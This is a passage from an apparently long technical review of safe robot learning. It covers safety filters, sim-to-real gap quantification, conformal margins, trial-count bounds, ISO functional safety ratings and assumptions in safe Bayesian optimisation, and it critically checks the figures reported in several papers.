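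In 200 simulated trials from difficult starting positions, a two-link arm avoided its obstacle 99.5 percent of the time with the updated safe set and 85 percent with a set based on a fixed, inaccurate mass. For a three-link arm, also tested in 200 trials, the figures were 39.5 and 27.5 percent. Adding damping to the joints made a good safety policy easier to learn, and the updated set then succeeded in 87 percent of trials. The quality of the safety policy therefore probably mattered more here than the uncertainty about the mass. Each update of the safe set took 0.10 to 0.25 seconds.

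The more recent filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts its switching threshold according to how wrong its earlier safety predictions were. The guarantee limits how often the filter's uncertainty estimates are wrong in the long run, so it doesn't rule out a crash on any particular run. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter to avoid both failures and regions where the model is highly uncertain. This filter becomes less restrictive as the model improves, and on two simulated tasks it reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with established methods.

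### Filters on real robots

In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) placed a barrier filter above a learned walking policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The filter changes the velocity command, while the policy still controls the joints. They recorded how the real robot's movement differed from its commands, trained a generative model to predict the difference, and included that prediction in the barrier condition. The robot used its own sensors to avoid obstacles indoors and pedestrians outdoors.

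SHIELD gives an upper bound on the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within K steps. This requires a bound on the variance of the safety margin h, which the team estimated from data, and a bound on how far h can fall below its expected value in one step, which they derived from the longest footstep. If the condition lets the expected margin shrink by a fixed percentage per step, the upper bound on the probability approaches 1 as K grows, so the guarantee covers only short walks.

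*ORN-CBF* (2025) tested learned barrier functions on a wheeled robot, with ten random obstacle layouts per method. It reports that the filter ran 200 checks per second on the robot's own computer. The barrier function's value h sometimes fell slightly below zero because of model mismatch and sensor noise, but a small buffer zone prevented collisions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), which appears to cover the same experiments, reports that the best planner without a filter succeeded in seven of ten runs.

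Adapting the model during the run can reduce the need for a buffer. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) compares the last three movements of a small drone with the predictions of 250,000 candidate models, one for each pair of horizontal forces on a 500-by-500 grid. The filter kept the drone clear of an obstacle while a payload swung beneath it. In these tests it used the best-fitting candidate, so it relied on adapting quickly rather than on choosing actions that were safe under every plausible model. A grid this fine is practical for two unknown forces, but six would require about 10¹⁶ candidates.

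The robot's surroundings can also differ from the model. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot had to avoid a drone that kept turning towards it, although training had assumed a constant heading and speed for the drone. In one situation, the robot collided with the drone when using a reachability filter but avoided it when using the LEAP filter.

### When the filter has no good answer

Sometimes no safe action is left, for example after someone pushes the robot. Wabersich and Zeilinger (*Predictive control barrier functions*, 2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. *FAITH* (2026) instead chooses actions that approximately minimize the predicted peak harm. A G1 humanoid with this filter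 recovered from a light push while avoiding nearby boxes. However, the method has no formal guarantee, and the demonstrations produced no safety statistics.

Sensing also adds delay and error. The FAITH robot receives ten laser scans and 50 joint commands per second, so it uses each scan for five commands. If the braking robot's distance reading were 0.1 seconds old, the wall would be 0.2 m closer than the distance the filter used.

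When computing time is limited, a filter with a more detailed model can check actions less often. Shirwatkar and colleagues simulate the full physics of a four-legged robot five footsteps ahead, but their filter can plan only three times a second, while the walking policy issues 50 commands a second. At 0.5 m/s, the robot moves 17 cm between plans. In simulation, the filter greatly reduced contact with obstacles, but the robot still touched them in about 30 time steps per run. The filter was given the exact obstacle positions, and its constraints were penalties that a high enough reward could outweigh.

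Even a perfect model doesn't prevent every failure. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) gave a lookahead filter an exact simulator and tested it on eight combinations of robot-arm policy and benchmark. Safety rose in all eight, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, but in one case it reached only 63.4 percent, up from 40.4. Model error can't explain the remaining failures, which probably occurred because the filter didn't look far enough ahead or had no good alternative action.

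A filter that keeps a robot safe can also prevent it from completing its task. In simulated parking tests in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026), a filter that followed only the policy's top-ranked route never reached a parking space in the 50 scenes where a wall blocked that route. A filter that considered all four of the policy's routes succeeded in 99 of 100 scenes, half of which had the wall, and had no collisions.

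### Training with a filter and deploying without one

Some teams use the filter only in training. In CBF-RL, the barrier filter corrects the policy's actions in simulation, and the reward penalises proposals that need correction. Both are meant to teach the policy to propose safe actions itself. Yang and colleagues argue that errors in a real robot's estimate of its own state make explicit filters hard to use at run time. Computing time is a weaker reason to drop the CBF-RL filter, since its correction takes only a few multiplications.

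The idea was tested on a simulated point robot in 1,000 random obstacle courses. A run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal without a collision.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone comes to depend on it. Without the filter, policies trained with both the filter and the reward penalty succeeded in 92.7 percent of trials, against 91.9 percent for the penalty alone. That difference is within the noise of 1,000 trials, so the penalty seems to account for most of the performance without the filter. Training with both had a clearer advantage under random disturbances to the motion, with 91.7 percent against 87.6 percent for the penalty alone. Even for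 the best policy, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1 percent to about 7 percent.

The team then ran a G1 humanoid without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when the velocity command pointed at them, and it climbed 0.3 m high steps that a policy trained without CBF-RL failed to climb. The paper does not report the number of trials or the success rate.

The filter's guarantee no longer holds once the filter is removed. The theorem in CBF-RL covers a controller that satisfies the barrier inequality at every state of a simplified model, and nothing shows that the trained network does so. Engineers can still test the frozen network on new simulated models, as they could any other policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the filter, and calls it critical to use the same one in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.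 The success rates above favour this approach wherever the robot can estimate its state well enough.

Small drones provide some evidence from hardware. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), drones made 18 flights without a safety filter around obstacles 0.16 m in radius. The policy treated the radius as 0.30 m to allow for the drone's size, tracking error and the sim-to-real gap. Drones entered this enlarged zone in four flights, but no propeller came within 3 cm of an obstacle. In a tight layout, two drones touched because the policy itself had steered them together.

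## Measuring safety on the real robot

Every guarantee so far depends on an assumed limit on how much the model differs from the robot, such as the range of μ, the norm bound B or the velocity error e in a barrier filter. Simulation alone cannot show whether that limit is large enough, because only the real robot includes every effect that the engineers forgot to model.

Suppose the braking robot's floor has μ = 0.3 and its brakes respond 0.1 seconds late. In one emergency stop from 2 m/s in an empty hall, the robot travels 0.88 m, of which 0.20 m is due to the delay and 0.68 m to the limited friction. The engineers can set D from the measured total without knowing this breakdown, or even that there is a delay. This is the best argument for basing guarantees on data from the deployed system.

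A team can measure either the model's errors or the policy's failures. Every step of every run gives a measurement of the model's error, so data accumulate quickly, but the team still has to work out what the errors mean for safety. Failures measure safety directly, but a good policy rarely fails, so data on failures accumulate slowly.

### Adding the measured error to the simulator

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the model's error and then put it into the simulator:

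1. Bring the robot to a random state and give it a random command.
2. Record its state a moment later, and compute the distance between that state and the model's prediction.
3. Repeat this N times and take the largest distance, Λ_N.
4. Add a random disturbance of size at most Λ_N to every step of the model.
5. Run the controller in this disturbed model in many random scenarios, and accept it if it passes.

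Finding the smallest bound Λ_N that covers all N distances is a scenario problem with one variable, so the zero-failure formula applies. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the distance for a new draw of state and command exceeds Λ_N with probability at most ε.

The experiments used a four-legged robot and the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech whose small wheeled robots researchers can control remotely. The model for both was a point that moves forward and turns exactly as commanded. On the Robotarium, 600 measurements gave Λ_N = 0.198. With 95 percent confidence, at most 0.5 percent of new draws exceed this value, and a larger set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with that bound. The four-legged robot had only 100 measurements, so the bound at the same confidence was 3 percent.

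The team tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot. Choosing among them can favour one that did well by chance, but the team also ran each final controller in 20,000 simulated scenarios, which confirmed a pass rate of at least 99 percent. Without further tuning, the controllers then succeeded in all 40 test runs on the Robotarium, where three other robots served as moving obstacles, and in all ten on the four-legged robot.

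The theorem is weaker than these results may make it seem, because it covers only one step at a time and a simulated run lasted up to 200 steps. If each step independently has a 99.5 percent chance of staying within the bound, the chance that all 200 do is only 37 percent. The simulator also draws a new disturbance at every step, which can understate the effect of a constant error such as a misaligned wheel.

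In one Robotarium step of 0.033 seconds, the model can advance at most 6.6 mm and turn at most 0.10 radians. The disturbance bound of 0.198, which mixes metres and radians, is almost twice the largest movement the model can make in that step. The good results may be due more to this generous margin than to the theorem.

A measured gap also applies only to the place where the team measured it. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) had a Unitree A1 walk in a laboratory, on grass, on sand and on a stone ramp. They scored how well its speed followed the command, with a positive score meaning a pass, and searched for the command at which the simulated and real scores differed most. The largest difference was 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on the ramp.

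The worst simulated score was 0.014, a narrow pass. Subtracting the laboratory gap gives −0.091, so the real robot could fail despite the pass in simulation. Its worst laboratory test did fail, scoring −0.045. The team thinks a drop in battery voltage weakened the motors.

### Gaps that vary with the state

A single bound has to cover the robot's worst state, so it is too large everywhere else. A simulation-gap function gives a separate bound for each state x and input u:

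|E_w f̂_i(x, u, w) − f_i(x, u)| ≤ γ_i(x, u).

Here f_i is a simple mathematical model's prediction for state coordinate i, f̂_i is the result from a detailed simulator with random noise w, and E_w averages over that noise. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network for γ. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) gives the version with noise and builds γ from simple functions such as polynomials.

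The method covers the state space with balls of radius r. For the centre of each ball and every possible input, it runs the simulator n times and compares the average result with the model. It then fits the lowest function that lies above all these differences by a margin. To complete the bound, it adds r times a limit on how quickly the quantities change between states, and a margin δ for estimating averages from n runs.

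If the noise has variance at most v, then by Chebyshev's inequality an average of n runs is off by more than δ with probability at most v/(δ²n). The method requires this bound on the variance, as well as a limit on the rate of change and a finite list of inputs. In practice, the team estimates the first two from data.

The method requires a lot of data. A simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had three state coordinates and 441 possible inputs. Covering its states with balls of the stated radius, 0.017, takes at least 4.9 million balls, and repeating each input 1,000 times in every ball would take more than two trillion simulated steps. Data collection took only 8.7 hours, so the team probably used far fewer combinations of ball and input. They may have relied on a wheeled robot moving the same way wherever it starts on a flat floor.

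A controller based on an earlier gap function, which ignored noise, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting position. The controller based on the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs. In a second case study, a pendulum stayed within its limits on average over 1,000 runs.

The comparison is good evidence that noise matters, but the formal guarantee for the TurtleBot is doubtful. Sangeerth and colleagues report a probability of 95.95 percent, but their formulas give about 57 percent with the variance bounds they list. Their bound on the position error is also about 11 cm per step, and the robot can travel only 1 cm per step, so no controller could be guaranteed to overcome a disturbance that large.

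Even with correct numbers, the guarantee would cover only the average path. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average path runs safely down the middle.

Both papers compare a model with a simulator, so neither accounts for error in the simulator itself. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real robots to future work. These measurements will be difficult because a simulator can repeat the same state 1,000 times, but a real robot never returns to exactly the same one.

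### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction computes a margin from past errors using only their ranking, and it does not require a limit on how quickly the errors change or a formula for their distribution.

Suppose the braking robot makes nine emergency stops from 1 m/s, and engineers record how much further it travels each time than the simulator predicted. The overshoots, in order of size, are 8.1, 8.8, 9.2, 9.7, 10.0, 10.4, 10.9, 11.3 and 12.0 cm. Nothing distinguishes a tenth stop under the same conditions from the other nine in advance, so each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest overshoot. The tenth therefore exceeds 12.0 cm with probability at most 1 in 10. If the robot brakes 12.0 cm earlier than the simulator predicts it needs to, it stops in time with probability at least 90 percent.

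In general, with n recorded errors and a permitted miss probability α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, there is no finite margin. A 99 percent guarantee therefore requires at least 99 stops.

The 90 percent is an average over all the sets of nine stops the engineers might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives too small a margin. To be 95 percent confident that their claim holds for the set they recorded, they can claim only 72 percent, because 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. Akella and colleagues use this stricter form for their Λ_N.

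A guarantee for a whole run requires summarizing each run as one number, such as its largest error. The ranking then compares only complete runs, so dependence between the errors within a run does not by itself invalidate the guarantee.

The argument assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Errors from independent stops under the same conditions are exchangeable, but a new policy usually breaks exchangeability by visiting new states. The overshoots of about 10 cm in the example could come from a 0.1-second brake delay. If a retrained policy drives at 2 m/s, the same delay adds about 20 cm, so the 12.0 cm margin is too small on every stop.

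One repair gives more weight to the recorded errors that resemble the new policy's behaviour. Suppose the old policy drove fast in 10 percent of runs and the new one does so in 50 percent. Each fast stop, recorded or new, then has weight 5, and each recorded slow stop has weight 0.56. For a 90 percent guarantee, a new fast stop may hold at most a tenth of the total weight, so the recorded weights must add up to at least 45. Because the recorded weights average about 1, this takes about 45 stops, compared with nine without weighting.

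Weighting assumes that the engineers know how often each policy drives fast and that the errors at a given speed have not changed. The old policy must also have driven fast at least occasionally, because otherwise the required weight is infinite, however much old data there is.

Another repair is to assume that the old and new distributions of errors differ by at most τ in total variation. The guaranteed probability then falls by at most τ. For τ = 0.09, a margin guaranteed to hold with 99 percent probability would still hold with at least 90 percent probability. The engineers have to justify τ, just as users of Gaussian processes have to justify B.

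Adaptive methods, including the one in Huriot and colleagues' safety filter, make no assumption about the shift. They enlarge the margin after a miss and shrink it otherwise. This limits only the long-run share of misses, so these methods suit errors that a robot can survive.

The most reliable remedy is to freeze the new policy and record new errors while it drives the real robot. The team can also simply count failures during these runs.

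### What trials without a failure prove

The zero-failure formula also applies to independent trials on the real robot. At 95 percent confidence, it gives these upper bounds on the failure rate:

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one SPiDR policy had no failures in its five runs on the race car, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent. With ten failure-free runs on the Go1, the upper bound would be 26 percent. Akella and colleagues' hardware runs give upper bounds of 7.2 percent for the Robotarium and 26 percent for the four-legged robot. These are much weaker than the 1 percent bound from their simulations, but they do not depend on a model.

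Unlike a sampled simulator, trials can test the actual robot on the actual floor where it will work. Ten stops on a customer's floor sample the noise there ten times, with the true μ and the true delay. They give little evidence about other customers' floors, so a company with 1,000 customers should also run trials on randomly chosen floors. The results apply only while conditions stay the same, and a wet floor or worn tyres can change those conditions quickly.

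Testing can be dangerous. A policy that fails in 1 percent of runs has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, so a team that wants to prove a 1 percent limit should expect some crashes during testing. Foam walls and low speeds reduce the damage, but low speeds also change the test conditions.

### Saving real trials with simulated ones

Simulated runs can reduce the number of real trials if the team measures how far the simulator is off. SureSim, the method that Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose, runs a policy in many simulated environments and repeats a random few of them on the real robot. The estimate of average real performance is

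average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score),

where the second average covers only the environments tested in both ways. If the policy scores 0.80 over all the simulations, but scores 0.10 less in reality than in simulation on the paired ones, the estimate is 0.70. The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however inaccurate the simulator is. A confidence interval then accounts for the limited number of runs of each kind.

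Simulation saves real trials only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores. If both kinds of score have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the differences have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is below σ² only when ρ is above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka Panda arm that had to pick up and place about 120 different objects. With 60 objects tested both on the robot and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the 90 percent interval for one policy's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25 percent fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for the same interval, and over 20 percent fewer for a second policy. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. When the team left out the hardest starting position, the second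 policy's correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

The savings are modest, and the experiment doesn't fully meet the conditions of the theorem, which requires all environments to come from one distribution. The extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection that the team had filtered to resemble the real ones. The team also tested control variates, an alternative method that uses the measured correlation to reduce the estimate's variance. It gave narrow intervals at 90 percent confidence but lost that advantage at higher confidence levels, and its intervals seemed to miss the true average more often as the team added simulations.

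Safety estimates face a harder limit, because simulation can't reveal a failure that occurs only on the real robot. Even if the real and simulated outcomes agree in all 60 paired trials, real-only failures could still occur in up to 4.9 percent of environments at 95 percent confidence, and a million more simulations would not change that figure. The low correlation between simulated and real violation rates in ManiGuard suggests that real and simulated outcomes often disagree. SureSim is therefore better suited to estimating average task success than to proving that a failure is rare.

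### The rates that functional safety demands

Engineers who certify machines work with much smaller numbers. Functional safety standards limit how often the parts of a machine that protect people, such as emergency stops, may fail dangerously. One common rating, performance level d in ISO 13849-1, requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

If failures occur at a constant rate, showing that limit by testing alone would take

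ln 20 / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours

without a failure, at 95 percent confidence. One robot would need 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would need about four months, and the count would start again after any change to the policy that might affect safety.

Certification does not depend on such tests. Engineers use the known failure rates of relays, sensors and processors to estimate how often the protection will fail, and they add duplicate parts and automatic checks so that a single fault doesn't disable it. This works for hardware that breaks at random. But an error in a trained network is present from the start and recurs whenever the same situation does, and no manufacturer's table lists a failure rate for it.

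Industrial robot standards largely avoid this problem by rating the protection separately from the task. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, has sections on protective stops, monitored speed limits and keeping a distance from people. A binding annex covers the measurement of stopping times and distances, so the standard relies on real tests for the quantity that matters in the braking example. Machine learning does not appear in its table of contents or its list of required standards.

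The minimum rating in the new edition is performance level d with a fault-tolerant design, or an equivalent under another standard, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*. One equivalent allows fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Showing that rate by testing would take about 6.8 million failure-free hours. The second part of the standard, which covers complete robot installations, sets a default level for each safety function. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists level d for a protective stop and the less strict level c for an emergency stop. Designers can depart from these defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

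ISO 13849-1 applies to the safety-related parts of a control system. A learned policy that moves an arm does not have to be one of those parts if something else reliably stops the arm when a person comes too close. A safety filter also separates protection from the policy, but engineers usually choose something much simpler, such as a scanner that cuts the power. If the design relies on the policy to avoid people, the policy becomes safety-related, and the team has to justify its failure rate.

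Much of current robot learning lies outside ISO 10218-1. The standard excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. It also excludes the driving hazards of arms mounted on mobile platforms. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that the use of safety standards in humanoid research lags behind the technology.

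Standards for walking robots are beginning to appear, and they mainly concern performance. Jin (2026) reports in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* that the first international standard for legged robots requires them to be tested on stairs, slopes and obstacles. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They require a robot to succeed in at least 90 percent of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm and recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). One of the six describes a simulated test platform on which companies can compare their robots.

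A robot needs 29 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. That is a realistic test, but it provides almost no evidence about failure rates near 10⁻⁶ per hour. The speed limit probably does more for safety. With μ = 0.3 and a 0.1-second delay, the wheeled robot would stop within about 9 cm at 0.5 m/s, compared with 88 cm at 2 m/s. Low speed reduces the effect of errors in friction and delay, even if neither error is measured. The simulated platform makes comparisons fairer, but passing a test there doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap.

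Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) reports that manufacturers may ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, while international safety standards specifically for humanoids are still in development. Generative Bionics keeps its humanoid's safety-critical control systems independent of its AI. This follows the industrial approach, which is harder to apply to a humanoid. An industrial arm can stop safely when it loses power, but a humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

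A humanoid's protective stop may therefore need a working balance controller. If that controller is a trained network, the network becomes part of the safety function. The team then needs either evidence of a failure rate so low that testing it would take millions of hours, or a simpler controller that can lower the robot to the ground.

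## The assumptions on which the approaches disagree

If an oil spill lowers μ to 0.25 on the braking robot's floor, the robot needs 0.82 m to stop. Every policy fitted to μ between 0.3 and 0.7 then brakes too late, and with D = 0.68 m the robot reaches the wall at 0.8 m/s. This happens whether the engineers searched for the worst case, sampled 688 floors, penalised disagreement or added a filter, because all four methods started from the same range.

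Much of the disagreement between the approaches is about whether anyone can justify the set of models, whether an average cost is the right thing to limit, and how much reward a robot should give up for safety.

### Whether the real robot lies within the assumed models

Engineers can at least measure a few floors before choosing a range for μ. For a learned function, the corresponding assumption is B, a bound on the RKHS norm of the model's error. Vignola and colleagues assume B is known, and the robotics guarantee in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) also relied on a known B a decade earlier. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue that, except in trivial cases, nobody can currently derive such a bound from realistic engineering knowledge.

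Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a controller by trying settings on the real machine. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far and tries only settings whose score has a lower confidence limit above a safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on an artificial function with a known norm, with a permitted failure probability of 1 percent.

| How the algorithm set its confidence band | Runs with an unsafe trial |
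|---|---|
| True norm | 0 |
| Norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
| Fixed multiplier of 2, ignoring the norm | 2,862 |

The last row matters most in practice, because published implementations usually fix the multiplier at 2, 3 or 4. The ActSafe code takes a similar shortcut by leaving out b_n.

The norm has many exact formulas, including one that treats it as a kind of energy that grows with rapid oscillation. But Fiedler and colleagues found none that turns what an engineer knows, such as a motor's torque limit, into a value of B. Choosing a huge value instead can make the confidence band so wide that no new setting qualifies as safe, and nobody can say what counts as huge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows the effects of setting B too low and too high on a function with norm 5. With B = 1 the algorithm made unsafe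 trials, and with B = 25 it failed to find the best setting in the trials available.

Data can refute a value of B but cannot confirm one. Let s be the function of smallest norm that passes through a set of noise-free measurements. Any other candidate f equals s + g, where g is zero at every measured input. In the geometry of the kernel the two parts are at right angles, so

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖g‖².

The measurements determine s and say nothing about g. If ‖s‖ = 2, they rule out B = 1.9, but B = 3 and B = 30 both remain possible. The choice matters because the error at a new input z can be as large as

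P(z) √(B² − ‖s‖²),

where P(z) depends only on the kernel and on where the measurements lie. The square root is 2.2 for B = 3 and 29.9 for B = 30.

Tokmak and colleagues estimate B, the upper bound on the true function's norm. They generate 1,000 random functions that fit the data, compute their norms, discard some of the largest and use the largest that remains as B. If the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution, the scenario approach limits the probability that B is too low. With their settings, that probability is at most 10 percent, at 99 percent confidence. In tests, B was too low for two of 200 artificial functions. The method also tuned two gains of a real pendulum's controller in 30 trials, none of which was unsafe.

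The test on artificial functions was an easy one, because both the test functions and the random functions were sums of randomly placed kernel pieces. It provides little evidence about a robot that resembles neither. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to a prior on the unknown function. The earlier *PACSBO* (2024) instead assumed that the random functions' norms were, on average, above the true function's norm. Engineers no longer have to guess B, but they have to assume that their robot is typical of a distribution, and a scenario guarantee is limited by the same assumption.

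Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, instead extrapolate from the norm of s. This norm rises as the measurements become denser, and for common kernels theory describes how quickly it approaches its limit. Their algorithms fit a curve to the rise and use it to estimate the limit. The estimates were close to every true norm they could calculate. But for sin(2πx) with the roughest kernel, the estimate meant as an upper bound was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. The method therefore doesn't guarantee an upper bound, and Wenzel and colleagues call the algorithms heuristic to some extent.

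Their method also requires noise-free values on a dense grid, with up to 6,561 points for a function of two inputs. A function of five inputs would need about 3.5 billion points at the same spacing. The method suits one of their examples, in which a fast approximation replaces a slow controller, because a computer can evaluate that controller anywhere without risk, but a robot's dynamics can't be evaluated this way.

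Fiedler and colleagues prefer to drop the norm and assume a limit on how fast the score can change, together with bounded noise. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) add in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that such a limit can come from physics or detailed simulation, and that practitioners have to judge it case by case. For μ of at least 0.3, the braking robot's stopping distance rises by at most 0.68 m for each extra metre per second, up to 2 m/s. If it stopped in 0.17 m from 1 m/s, it will therefore stop within 0.31 m from 1.2 m/s. The figure of 0.68 still depends on the assumed range of μ, and on the oily floor it would be 0.82. But an engineer can understand and dispute it, which is hardly possible with B, so a limit on the rate of change seems the better assumption wherever contact doesn't make the outcome jump.

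A range that was correct when tested can also become wrong later. Suppose the robot weighs 20 kg and its brakes can apply at most 100 N. On a floor with μ = 0.5, friction limits the braking force and the robot stops in 0.41 m. Adding a 20 kg payload doubles the available friction, but the brakes can still apply only 100 N. The robot now decelerates at 2.5 m/s² and needs 0.80 m to stop, as if μ were about 0.25, even though the floor has not changed. Worn brakes would have the same effect.

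Tests can expose such changes but cannot rule them out. A stop from 2 m/s that takes more than 0.68 m proves that the range or the model is wrong, but a shorter stop shows only that the robot stopped as expected that time. If oil covers 1 percent of the floor, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 stops at random places will all miss it. Samari and colleagues accordingly describe the mismatch between a fitted model and the true system as difficult to quantify.

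No experiment can prove that a method's assumptions hold for a particular robot, but experiments could establish whether they usually hold. To do this, teams would have to state B, or a range, before deployment, log every prediction error for months, and publish how often the errors left the band. The race-car and pendulum experiments were far too short to show the effects of wear.

### Why untried actions require prior knowledge

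Data alone cannot certify an action that the robot has not yet tried in its current state. For any finite set of logs, there is a dynamics function that fits every log and sends the robot into a wall after that action. A method can certify the action only if it makes an assumption that excludes such functions, such as a limit on how abruptly the dynamics change.

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) starts with a set of possible dynamics and, after each run, keeps those that match the observations. It counts a starting state as safe only if the system would stay in the safe region under every remaining candidate.

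In the system x_{t+1} = a x_t, the number a is unknown and x must stay between −1 and 1 for one step. If the engineers know that a lies between −4 and 4, they can safely start at x = 0.25. If the next state is then 0.5, they learn that a = 2 and that every start between −0.5 and 0.5 is safe. If they know only that the system is linear, the only start they can guarantee is safe is x = 0, where the state stays at 0 and they learn nothing about a.

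For noise-free linear systems with n state variables, Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that either learns the dynamics exactly from at most n safe runs or proves that safe learning is impossible. Engineers must state their prior knowledge as linear inequalities, and can then find out whether those assumptions are sufficient without risking the machine.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that, at every step, sees a situation and either acts or asks a perfectly safe mentor what to do. The paper assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly safe in similar ones, with a risk that grows by at most L per unit of distance between them. Theorem 4.1 shows that, even with this mentor, any learner that asks on a share of steps tending to zero as the number of steps T grows has a worst-case probability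 of causing a catastrophe that tends to 1.

The proof divides the situations into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, independently of which is safe in the other sections. A wrong action carries only a small risk because the sections are narrow, but the learner has to guess wherever it has not asked, and the risks add up.

With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the wrong action has an average risk of 0.0025 percent. A learner that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000.

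This is a worst case, and few robots face situations whose safe actions are so unrelated. Plaut and colleagues show that the impossibility result no longer applies if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The learner becomes almost as safe as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on its extra risk shrinks like T^{−1/(2n+1)}, where n is the number of inputs. For 45 inputs, as on the race car that Vignola and colleagues used, a million times more steps would reduce the bound by only 14 percent.

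*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) sorts research on safe exploration by where the missing knowledge comes from. Some methods assume that the safety constraint is known in advance, while others assume a fallback action that is known to be safe. A robot can also gain this knowledge through accidents. The algorithm in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) identifies unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps, but only by accepting some exposure to unsafe events, which may be reasonable in a padded hall but is unacceptable next to people.

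### Whether a bound on expected cost counts as safety

According to *Learning When Not to Learn*, methods with a safe fallback often also assume that the fallback stays below the limit by a known amount and that the violation at any step is bounded. Together, these assumptions allow the robot to explore aggressively with a known probability. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 1 per run, the fallback's cost is 0.5, and no run's cost can exceed 100. The robot may then do anything in one run out of 200, even wreck itself, and still satisfy the constraint, because the expected cost stays below 1.

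Markov's inequality gives the general limit. If C is the cost of one run, the runs with C ≥ c alone contribute at least c · P(C ≥ c) to the average, so

P(C ≥ c) ≤ d/c.

A budget of 5 allows a cost of 100 or more in up to 5 percent of runs. A policy that costs 100 in 5 percent of runs and nothing in the others meets the budget, so this bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions. The bound gives no information about costs at or below the budget d.

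There are still good reasons to use expected cost. As and colleagues value keeping safety separate from the task reward, and they could combine SPiDR with three different solvers because its constraint has the standard form. Vignola and colleagues point out that CMDPs inherit many planning results from ordinary decision problems and can express other notions of safety.

Setting the cost to 1 at the first unsafe step of a run and 0 at all other steps answers part of the objection. The state needs a flag to record whether an unsafe step has occurred. Without discounting, the expected cost then equals the probability that the run is unsafe, so a budget of d = 0.001 allows one unsafe run in 1,000. The race car's budget instead limited the expected loss of kinetic energy to 15 units. By Markov's inequality, that still permits a loss of 150 units or more in up to a tenth of runs.

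But rare failures are harder to train on. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 simulated runs for each policy.

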